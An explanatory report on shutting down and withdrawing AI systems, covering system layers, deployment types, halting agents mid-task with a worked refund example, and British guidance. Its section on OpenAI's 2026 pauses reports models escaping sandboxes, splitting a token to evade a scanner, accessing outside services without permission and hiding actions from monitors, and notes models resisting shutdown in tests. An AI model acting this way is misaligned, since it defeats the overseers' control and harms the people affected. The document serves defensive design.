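# Shutting down and withdrawing deployed AI systems: what stops, who is affected, and how to design for it

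## What does it mean to withdraw an AI system?

Withdrawing an AI system means ending or narrowing its use after people have started to rely on it. A company may switch off a chatbot for a weekend, remove a model from one country, go back to last month's version, or close a product permanently after six months' notice. The effects of these withdrawals differ greatly, mostly because an AI system has several layers, which often have different owners, and one layer can be stopped while the others keep running.

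The provider is the company that runs a model and offers it to others, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products, such as a bank, a ministry or a shop. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the two roles similarly, but it uses "withdrawal" more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a withdrawal as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service once deployers have it is a "recall". Most of what newspapers call shutting down an AI would be a recall under the Act, though in ordinary usage "withdrawal" covers both.

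### The parts that someone can stop

The model is the lowest layer of an AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the border between "model" and "system" badly blurred. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The trained parameters are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs, but they do nothing while they are only stored on a disk.

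Four more parts make the weights useful. The running service is a set of machines that load the weights and answer requests, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The product is what a person sees and types into. Agent software lets the model carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as databases, code and payment services. Credentials are the keys, tokens and accounts that let this software act inside other systems.

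Suppose an online shop has a support chatbot. The model provider stores the weights and runs the service. The shop wrote the chat window and the agent software, which can look up orders and issue refunds. It gave the agent software separate keys for the order database and the payment company.

| Who stops what | What ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stops serving the model | The chatbot's answers; every request returns an error | The chat window, the agent software and both keys |
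| The shop takes down the chat window | Customers' conversations | The model, for the provider's other customers, and any refund job that the agent runs on a timer |
| The shop stops the agent software | Order look-ups and refunds | General answers in the chat window; both keys still work |
| The shop cancels the payment key | Refunds | The conversation, in which the chatbot may go on promising refunds |
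| The provider deletes the stored weights | The ability to start new copies | Copies already loaded on running machines, until someone stops those too |

Problems in the last column tend to be overlooked. A shop told that "the model is off" may assume that nothing can access its payment account any more, but access remains possible as long as the key is valid.

A company can withdraw a model from one service and keep it in another, or withdraw a service and keep the model. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, its consumer product, on 13 February, with no change in the API. According to OpenAI, business and education customers kept the model inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April. The company's later schedule has the API accepting requests for GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, about eleven months after consumers lost access in ChatGPT. Microsoft set 26 August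 2026 as the end of its Assistants API, a layer for building assistants on top of OpenAI's models, but its notice did not withdraw the models themselves. Developers still had a working model but had to rebuild the software that used the Assistants API.

Which part of a system an order reaches also matters legally. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had collected and processed to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban restricted the service but did not reach the model, where the disputed data may already have been embedded. They also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible rather than the underlying model because components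 they had added drew the material out, so replacing the model in such a case might not fix anything.

The same model can also be shut down on one platform while it remains available on another. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of which models it still serves, gives dates for the platforms that Anthropic operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own. Shutting down a model can also disable what customers have built on it. A customer who has fine-tuned an OpenAI model (trained it further on the customer's own examples) loses the tuned version on the day that OpenAI shuts down the underlying model.

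All of this depends on networks, chips and electricity. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 policy explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, sorts emergency stops by the level at which they act and gives each level one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical means to carry out a stop. The owner doesn't have to be the company that made the model. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or a great many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader stops disrupt more people and services that weren't the target.

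### Suspension, restriction, rollback and retirement

A suspension is a withdrawal that is meant to be temporary and usually happens at short notice. The best-known example is the suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic listed both as active in December.

A restriction removes some users, uses or functions and leaves the rest. The same action can be both a restriction and a suspension. Italy's 2023 ban suspended OpenAI's whole service for people in Italy, but it was a restriction from OpenAI's perspective because the service remained available in other countries.

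In a rollback, the provider or deployer replaces the current model with an earlier version. This is the least disruptive option because users keep a working service, though with older behaviour. It requires an earlier version that somebody can still run and that is free of the original fault.

Retirement is the planned and lasting end of a model's service, announced in advance. Providers use different terms for the stages of withdrawal, and these can mislead. At Anthropic, a "deprecated" model still works but has a replacement and usually an end date, while requests to a "retired" model fail. OpenAI calls the last stage "shutdown" and defines it as the point where a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, though some developers may be able to keep using the model after that date by arranging dedicated capacity.

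Retiring a model seldom involves deleting it. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that deletion almost never happens, and the providers' documents support this. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity makes sense only if the weights are kept past the shutdown date. Companies instead stop keeping machines ready to answer requests for an old model, because that is the expensive part. Most withdrawals are therefore technically reversible by whoever holds the weights, even when the announcement sounds final.

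### Five groups of measures

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up what appears to be the first systematic list of things a developer can do about a model already in use. The list has five groups and borrows heavily from an appendix that Shevlane and colleagues published the same year. The paper addresses catastrophic risks that testing before release misses, or that appear afterwards because users find ways to get more out of a model than its developers expected. Most of the list also applies to less severe problems.

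The developer can limit who uses a system by blocking particular people or groups, as OpenAI did when it cut off visitors from Italy. It can also keep an allowlist of users who retain access when everyone else loses it. Some providers now restrict access this way from the start. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists certain cybersecurity models as available only to approved defenders, in two tiers.

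With *limits on frequency*, the developer caps how many prompts a user may send, how many calls a model may make to other software, or how many people and applications may use it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company raises its hourly prompt limit. Home-made agents, which used to stall a few minutes into every hour, become practical, and someone soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company slows the misuse while keeping the model available by restoring the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services.

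*Limits on capabilities.* A developer can filter dangerous outputs, reduce how much text a model can process at once, or remove the option of fine-tuning. OpenAI removed fine-tuning in stages during 2026, barring first new customers and then inactive ones from creating fine-tuning jobs, while models that customers had already tuned kept working. OpenAI's notice reads like an ordinary product decision, but it limits capabilities in the same way. Developers can also train a model to refuse, which steers it away from dangerous outputs but does not remove the underlying ability.

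A developer can limit how a system is used by forbidding high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars, and penalising customers who ignore the ban. This only works if the developer knows who its customers are and what they are building. The developer can also limit the model's tools, for example by stopping it from browsing the web or calling other programs. This is an inconvenience for a chatbot but close to a shutdown for an agent, which can still produce text but can no longer act on other systems.

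*Full shutdown* means pulling the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, and barring its return until an independent review approves it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it produced false information. Both decisions were easy because hardly anyone depended on either system. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to do this as other firms build models more deeply into their products, because a shutdown can then break applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

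Developers can combine the five measures, and the 2023 paper recommends fitting the combination to the threat. Feldgoise and colleagues give governments similar advice: look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, then find out who controls it. This is sensible, but the 2023 paper gives only a list of options and some invented scenarios, with no evidence about how often a narrow measure is enough. In one scenario, a company whose filters are failing considers keeping access for its allowlisted customers, but shuts the model down for everybody because it concludes that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

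### Where the switch does not reach

Every measure on the list assumes that somebody controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues state that their scheme does not cover models such as BLOOM or Llama-2, whose developers had published the weights, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that anyone can download such weights, modify them, share them and run them on their own computers, and that nobody can recall them. The original developer can close the copy it hosts, and a deployer can switch off the copy on its own servers, but neither action affects copies that other people hold.

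Most of the remaining work has to be done before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the safeguards on published weights are relatively easy to remove. It calls for careful filtering of training data and for tests of worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, since prevention alone will not be enough. A leak does the same damage as a release, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to be careful about partner companies that hold copies of the weights.

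A deployer that runs its own copy of a published model can keep using it even if the provider later decides to withdraw it.

### Four kinds of deployment

How an AI system reaches its users largely determines who can stop it and who is harmed when it stops. Most systems reach users in one of four ways.

An internal assistant is a system that an organisation offers only to its own staff, who read its output and decide whether to use it. The organisation controls shutdown, and its employees lose the service when the system is withdrawn.

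An agent in a production system works on live data and services that customers or operations depend on. The deployer normally controls the shutdown, and has to stop the agent software and each of its credentials separately. Stopping the agent may leave work half finished, and the loss falls on whoever was relying on the task, including people who never knew that an agent was doing it.

Some providers decide separately for each organisation whether to grant access, typically for models with dangerous capabilities. The provider, sometimes under government pressure, can then cut off one organisation without interrupting service for the others.

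A provider-hosted model runs on the machines of the provider or a cloud company, and many customers reach it over a network. Whoever operates those machines can shut the model down. When they do, all the customers on that platform lose it at the same moment, and so do the customers' own customers.

One system can fit more than one of these arrangements. The shop's chatbot was both an agent in a production system and a tenant of a provider-hosted model, and internal assistants are often both too. StateChat, the US State Department's in-house chatbot, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 until President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to get rid of Anthropic's tools. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the department replaced the model with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Staff still had StateChat, but its knowledge now stopped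 at May 2024, while a source told the outlet that the earlier version had drawn on data from June 2025. Reuters' *US State Department switches to OpenAI* reports that the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services moved to drop Anthropic's products on the same day as the State Department. A spokesman told FedScoop that the change affected roughly 100 Treasury engineers who had been using those products to write code. Each department ran its own tools and could have switched them off separately, but all of them had to find a replacement at once because they had built on the same company's models.

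## What happens when an organisation switches off its own internal assistant?

An internal assistant is usually the easiest AI system to stop. For example, an insurer's claims handlers might use one to summarise medical files and draft letters. The insurer runs the tool, so it can stop it without anyone else's agreement, and its sign-in system lists every user. Within an hour, an administrator can close the sign-in page, cancel the key the tool uses to call the model, and email all the users. The handlers go back to reading the files themselves. Half-finished drafts stay on their screens until they are completed or deleted.

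A handler also reads each letter the assistant drafts before it goes to a customer, but this protects the insurer only to the extent that handlers read carefully. Someone who has approved four hundred good summaries in a row probably doesn't check the next one very closely, so if the insurer switches the assistant off because of a fault, some faulty letters may already have gone out. To find them, the insurer needs a record of which letters the assistant drafted, and it must be able to open that record after the assistant is gone.

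Outside orders sometimes limit the owner's choice. The State Department changed StateChat's model because of a presidential order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Most organisations, though, can stop an internal assistant whenever they like, but doing so disrupts how their staff work.

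### Slower work and unapproved tools

People who lose an assistant work more slowly, but the slowdown is hard to measure because many of the figures are users' own estimates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll in which 130 employees from the company's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. If four is right, a researcher who loses all AI for a five-day week does about as much as they would in a day and a quarter with it, or in two and a half days if the true figure is two.

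Both calculations assume that the researcher has no AI left, because Anthropic asked for that comparison. An organisation that withdraws one model and keeps another loses less. Some work, however, is not realistic for people to do by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Anthropic had switched Claude off halfway through, probably nobody would have finished the job by hand.

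When an organisation switches off its internal assistant, staff with deadlines may turn to consumer chatbots rather than wait. An insurance claims handler, for example, can paste a medical file into a personal account on their phone in a few seconds. The insurer then has no log of what the handler entered or what the chatbot returned. If the insurer switched off its own tool because of a privacy problem, it now has a worse one. Blocking chatbot websites on office laptops helps a little, but staff can still use their phones.

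It is hard to know how often staff turn to unapproved tools after a stop, since those who do have good reason to keep quiet. A week without complaints could mean that staff are coping or that they have all found another tool. They are presumably most tempted when the stop is long, management doesn't explain it and there is no approved replacement. StateChat's users had less reason to look elsewhere, because the department gave them an older model.

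### Skills after months of assistance

The best direct evidence on fading skills comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied doctors' results without the software after it had become routine.

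*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń's team compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced the software and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the data fit anything from a slight decline to a very serious one. After the team adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

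The study's weakness is that it compared one period with a later one, without assigning doctors or patients at random. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have dropped without any doctor getting worse. The review also lists seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations, and it found no other study that tested the effect directly.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, which seems right. The introduction to a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, also calls the evidence scarce. It adds that recent studies of everyday practice have questioned whether the software improves detection as much as randomised trials had suggested. If the software does erode endoscopists' skills and helps less than those trials suggested, a clinic could lose more when it switches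 the software off than it had gained while using it.

The Polish study also differs from a shutdown because the software was in routine use during the second period, when the team looked at the examinations that doctors did without it. After a real withdrawal, every examination would be unassisted. The doctors might recover their old rate within weeks, but this kind of three-month comparison can't show whether they would.

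The six-point figure can't be applied to programmers or office workers, because spotting a small growth on a moving video is a different skill from writing a letter or software and may fade at a different speed. Some programmers now get little practice at writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes an employee's report that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Engineers there increasingly direct and review what Claude writes. Reviewing keeps some of a programmer's knowledge in use, but it doesn't replace practice at writing code. Whether that employee would now write worse code is an open question.

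Staff who lose the assistant may also find it harder to get help from colleagues. Another Anthropic employee described how people used to rely on small favours from each other, such as help getting a script running. Claude does this faster and without anyone owing a favour, so people ask each other less.

### AI laboratories and their own models

AI laboratories probably depend on internal AI more than any other organisations. They are both provider and deployer, and they often use a model before anyone outside can. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says line counts almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

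Anthropic has since published figures on its research as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either leads or collaborates in more than 90% of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. These are the company's own numbers, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring such things and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. Even if the true shares are much lower, a sudden stop would interrupt thousands of tasks at once, and each engineer would have to take over several pieces of work that AI had been doing.

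At this scale the insurer's main protection has largely gone, because no person reads the output of 30,000 agents before it takes effect. Anthropic relies instead on an automatic monitor, which checks every action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system looks for problems afterwards and sends roughly 50 cases a week to people. An internal assistant of this kind has become an agent, and switching it off involves many of the same difficulties as stopping other agents.

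A laboratory that stops its main model also loses a tool for repairing its own systems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and it found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken two to three days without Claude. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes to the company's code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Without Claude, engineers would write more code by hand, possibly out of practice, and would lose the reviewer that checks it. Even with the model running, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

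### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has suspended its own internal use of models several times in 2026, and its accounts are the best available record of such suspensions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes one suspension. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given it to a limited group of staff under monitoring.

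The model's persistence caused the trouble. In one test it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. But the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it ran in, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and posted the result.

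In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner found an access token in its code and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, which the program rejoined when it ran. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner, but the scanner checked only single actions, and each piece looked harmless by itself.

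OpenAI paused internal deployment of this model because of such incidents, but the pause could not undo the GitHub submission. Although OpenAI closed the submission quickly, other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no great harm because it only revealed a better way to train a small model, but a leaked customer file would have been just as impossible to retrieve.

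Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention in that time.

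The label "low severity" is too mild for at least one case, in which the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out. Letting the user clear the alarm is also awkward, because the user is the person who most wants the task finished.

A larger stop followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume and which needed changes first. The company says meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A good part of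 that comes from working out what can be switched back on after the stop.

By August, OpenAI had a written rule for responding to the next alarm. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automatic monitoring should alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

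The next alarm came on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited weak filtering in the service that translates web names into addresses to question an outside chatbot without permission. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, although under the August rule it should have ended within the hour. OpenAI's investigation found that staff had expected an automatic stop that never happened, and that this caused confusion.

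OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). By that account, staff could still use older models, and could perhaps still ask the newest ones questions without tools. But OpenAI later said it had resumed "internal inference", meaning any running of the models inside the company, which suggests a wider pause. Either way, the pause affected research environments, which Exame notes are separate from those that serve customers.

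The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI announced on 23 October. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October only fits 20 September.) During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access during training of its most advanced models, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

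OpenAI decided to restart based on its own assessment. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

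### Designing an internal assistant for shutdown

Every internal assistant needs a named owner who can stop it without asking anyone, and a deputy for nights and holidays. A time limit like OpenAI's is worth copying because it settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure. But the events of September showed that a rule and an attentive reviewer aren't enough if people think a machine has already stopped the assistant. The owner should check that activity has actually stopped, and should practise stopping the assistant on an ordinary day to find out whether the switch works.

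An earlier model is the most convenient fallback. The organisation has to keep it connected, test it on real tasks, and track when the provider will retire it. The drop in quality can be large. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so a return to the earlier level would mean about 26%. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Routine letters would presumably suffer much less. An older model can also be safer because it is weaker, as with the OpenAI models that gave up when the sandbox blocked them.

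This fallback works when the fault is in the new model. It fails if the fault is in software that both models share, or if the organisation has to drop the provider, as the State Department did. An important tool should therefore also have a second provider's model ready.

People should do some tasks without the assistant often enough to remember how. The insurer might have each handler summarise a few files a week unaided, starting with the kind where a mistake would hurt a customer most. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unassisted colonoscopies each in the three months after the software was introduced, between two and three a week, and their detection rate still fell. So the organisation should also measure the results of unaided work, and should begin before it introduces the assistant, because the drop in Poland was visible only by comparison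 with figures from the months before.

Finally, the tools for monitoring and repairing the system must not run on the model being stopped. Otherwise, switching off the model also switches off the alarm, the code reviewer and the quickest way to find out what went wrong. For the insurer, a log that opens in a spreadsheet and a printed list of phone numbers will probably do. A laboratory with 30,000 agents needs separate software or a different model for monitoring, and it may have to accept that a weaker monitor will miss some problems a stronger one would catch.

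## What happens when an agent is stopped while it is working in production systems?

An agent in a production system does much of its work inside other people's software. It tells a payment company to move money, changes a record in a database or books a courier. If the deployer stops the agent partway through, some of those jobs stay half done and others continue without it.

Stopping an agent can leave some of its tasks half done, as an invented example shows. The online shop with the support chatbot has recalled a kettle and owes 400 customers $80 each, $32,000 in total. Its agent handles every refund in four steps: it records the refund in the shop's ledger, sends an instruction to the payment company, waits for confirmation, and emails the customer. It works on about a dozen refunds at once. Somebody sees the agent doing something odd and stops it. By then it has completed 250 refunds,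 hasn't started 138, and has partly processed the other 12.

### What carries on without the agent

The only reliable effect of ending an agent's process (its running program) is that the agent can't choose another step. A payment company, for example, will still pay out on an instruction it received a second before the stop. An opinion piece in Gulf News describes a similar payment workflow, in which the business has to find out after the stop whether the payment is pending, is completed or can still be cancelled.

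Other work may be waiting in a queue. Suppose the agent also requested 400 return labels from the warehouse software. That software prints labels in batches overnight, so it will print them even after the agent is stopped. The agent may also have scheduled a task, such as a reminder every morning to customers who haven't sent their kettle back. The machine's timer will start that task whether or not the agent is still running.

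An agent can start other agents, which run as separate processes, often on different machines, and don't necessarily end when the first one does. The agent's credentials also remain valid after it stops. Even cancelling a key doesn't always work immediately, because some services accept a token until the expiry time written in it, without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares agents with older systems that people have had to stop. An escalator has one motor and a red button that anyone may press. A process plant has to shut down in sequence, and stopping one processing unit affects the others on the line. Perez puts agents in a separate class because many parties share control of them, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The kettle refunds involve at least the shop, the payment company, the email service,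 the warehouse and the model's provider, and none of them can stop everything alone.

### The order of a stop

If the agent isn't doing serious damage at that moment, the shop has time to stop it in an orderly way:

1. Block new tasks. The shop closes the list of refunds, so that the 138 stay untouched, and prevents the agent from starting other agents or scheduling anything.
2. Settle or reverse the work in progress. Staff, or a separate program, bring each of the 12 refunds to a clean end. This has to happen early because it needs a working payment key and a network connection.
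3. Revoke the credentials. The shop cancels every key at the service that issued it. This also shuts out forgotten copies of the agent and anyone who has copied a key.
4. Cut network access. This catches what the previous step missed, such as tokens that haven't expired and internal systems that never asked for a key.
5. Preserve the logs. The shop copies them to a place where the agent could never write, before anyone wipes or restarts the machines.
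6. Check the connected systems. Staff look at the payment company's records, the email service and the warehouse queue, and look again the next day for anything that arrived late.

When waiting is dangerous, the shop should reverse this order. If an attacker has taken over the agent and is sending refunds to their own accounts, tidying up the 12 unfinished refunds first gives the attacker more time. The shop should cut the network, revoke the keys, and sort out the unfinished refunds by hand afterwards. It should leave the disconnected machine switched on until someone has copied its memory, because turning it off would destroy that evidence. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes this kind of "hard stop", which immediately ends network connections and running software and revokes the keys of the agent and any associated agents.

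For the shop, the choice is easy once the danger is clear, because an abrupt stop leaves 12 refunds worth $960 in doubt, while an attacker could take more than that in a minute. The choice is much harder when the interruption is itself dangerous. An agent cut off halfway through moving a hospital's patient records from one database to another may leave neither database usable. Perez points out that even an escalator can injure riders when it stops without warning.

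### Twelve refunds in the middle

After the stop, the shop's records show the following.

| Where the refund stopped | Number | Amount | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 250 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| In the ledger only | 5 | $400 | Send the payment |
| Sent to the payment company, no confirmation | 4 | $320 | Ask the payment company what happened |
| Paid, customer not told | 3 | $240 | Send the email |
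| Not begun | 138 | $11,040 | Start from the first step |

The easiest mistake is to restart the 12 from the first step. The five customers who were only in the ledger are correctly paid for the first time, but the three who have already been paid get a second $80, and so do the other four if their instructions went through. The shop can lose up to $560 by paying seven people twice. If it has lost track of where the agent was and restarts all 400, it can pay up to 257 people twice and lose $20,560.

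Doing nothing about the 12 is also a mistake. The ledger shows all of them as refunded, but five customers have not received their money and another four may not have, so the shop could owe $720. It will probably find out when customers email to complain.

Software engineers have long used idempotency keys to prevent double payments. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The key is a label that the shop attaches to each payment request, for example "kettle recall, order 7719". The payment company stores the label with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same label, the company returns the stored result instead of paying again. With these keys, the shop could restart all 400 refunds and each customer would end up with exactly $80 from the payment company.

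This works only if the second request has the same label as the first. The shop has to create the label from something that won't change, such as the order number, and save it before the first attempt. If the agent creates a new label when it restarts, the payment company treats the request as a new refund and pays it. Ordinary code should create the labels, because a language model that plans the same job twice may well word things differently. Payment companies also delete old labels, sometimes after as little as a day, and other companies don't recognize them, so if staff give up on the agent and pay the 12 by bank transfer, they lose the protection. The ledger and the email service need their own checks, or the restart will produce 262 duplicate ledger entries and at least 250 duplicate emails.

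If a refund was wrong in the first place, an idempotency key doesn't help, and the shop needs a compensating action, a new step that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Suppose the recall notice listed the wrong kettle. The shop can cancel the five refunds that exist only in the ledger by writing opposite entries. For the 253 customers it has certainly paid, it has to ask for the money back or, if its terms allow, charge their cards. Some will pay, but others will object or will have closed the card.

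The four unconfirmed refunds need the most care. If the shop reverses them before it knows whether they went through, it may take $80 from a customer who never received the refund. A compensating action can also stall halfway or run twice, so it needs its own idempotency key.

Some effects can't be reversed either way. The shop can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first email and may have bought another kettle with the refund. If the agent had sent a list of customers' addresses to a stranger, the stranger would still have it. A deleted record is gone unless somebody kept a backup. Steps like these need a check before the agent takes them.

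### What factory machines can teach

Engineers who design factory machinery have worked on a similar problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately and lets them coast. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on afterwards.

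A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after its motor loses power, but a motor that still has power may be able to brake it much sooner. The standard therefore allows either category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop. It doesn't allow category 2, because a machine that still has power after it stops can start moving again.

The standard has no rules for software agents, so its stop categories apply here only by analogy. An agent's equivalent of power is its credentials and network access, which let it act on other systems. A category 0 stop removes both immediately and leaves the 12 refunds in progress at whatever stage they have reached. A category 1 stop blocks new refunds, finishes the 12, and then removes access, so the shop ends with 262 complete and 138 not begun. A category 2 stop produces the same numbers but lets the agent keep its access. This is convenient if the shop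 only wants to update its database for ten minutes, but it is a bad way to stop an agent that someone no longer trusts.

Category 1 looks like the best choice for most faults, but a small separate program should finish the 12 refunds, because leaving them to the agent would mean relying on the thing that went wrong. The program should read the record of each refund and follow fixed rules, with a time limit after which access ends whether or not the refunds are finished. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

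Unlike a saw, which eventually and visibly comes to rest after a factory cuts its power, an agent can leave work running after it loses access. For example, the warehouse may still be printing labels. The shop reaches a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm and staff can leave it alone, only after somebody checks the queues, the timers and the other agents.

### The British guidance of August 2026

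The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt traffic between the agent and the model behind it.

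Most agents are ordinary software that repeatedly calls a model to choose the next action. Cutting off access to the model therefore stops these agents from choosing new actions, even if nobody has yet found the machine they are running on. But scripts that an agent has already written and scheduled can still run without the model, so the other shutdown steps are still necessary.

Much of the advice is about preparations that make an agent easier to stop. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of human users, and only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC counts every key, authorised connection and open session as part of the agent's "blast radius", the area it can damage if it goes wrong. Credentials should last for the shortest workable time. Better still, a proxy (a program that stands between the agent and the outside service) can add the key to each request,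 so that the agent never sees it. The shop could then cut off payments in one place and would not have to worry about copied keys.

Short-lived credentials can expire before the stopped agent's unfinished work is settled. If the payment key expires every ten minutes and only the agent can renew it, stopping the agent may leave the program that settles the 12 refunds without a valid key. That program therefore needs its own key.

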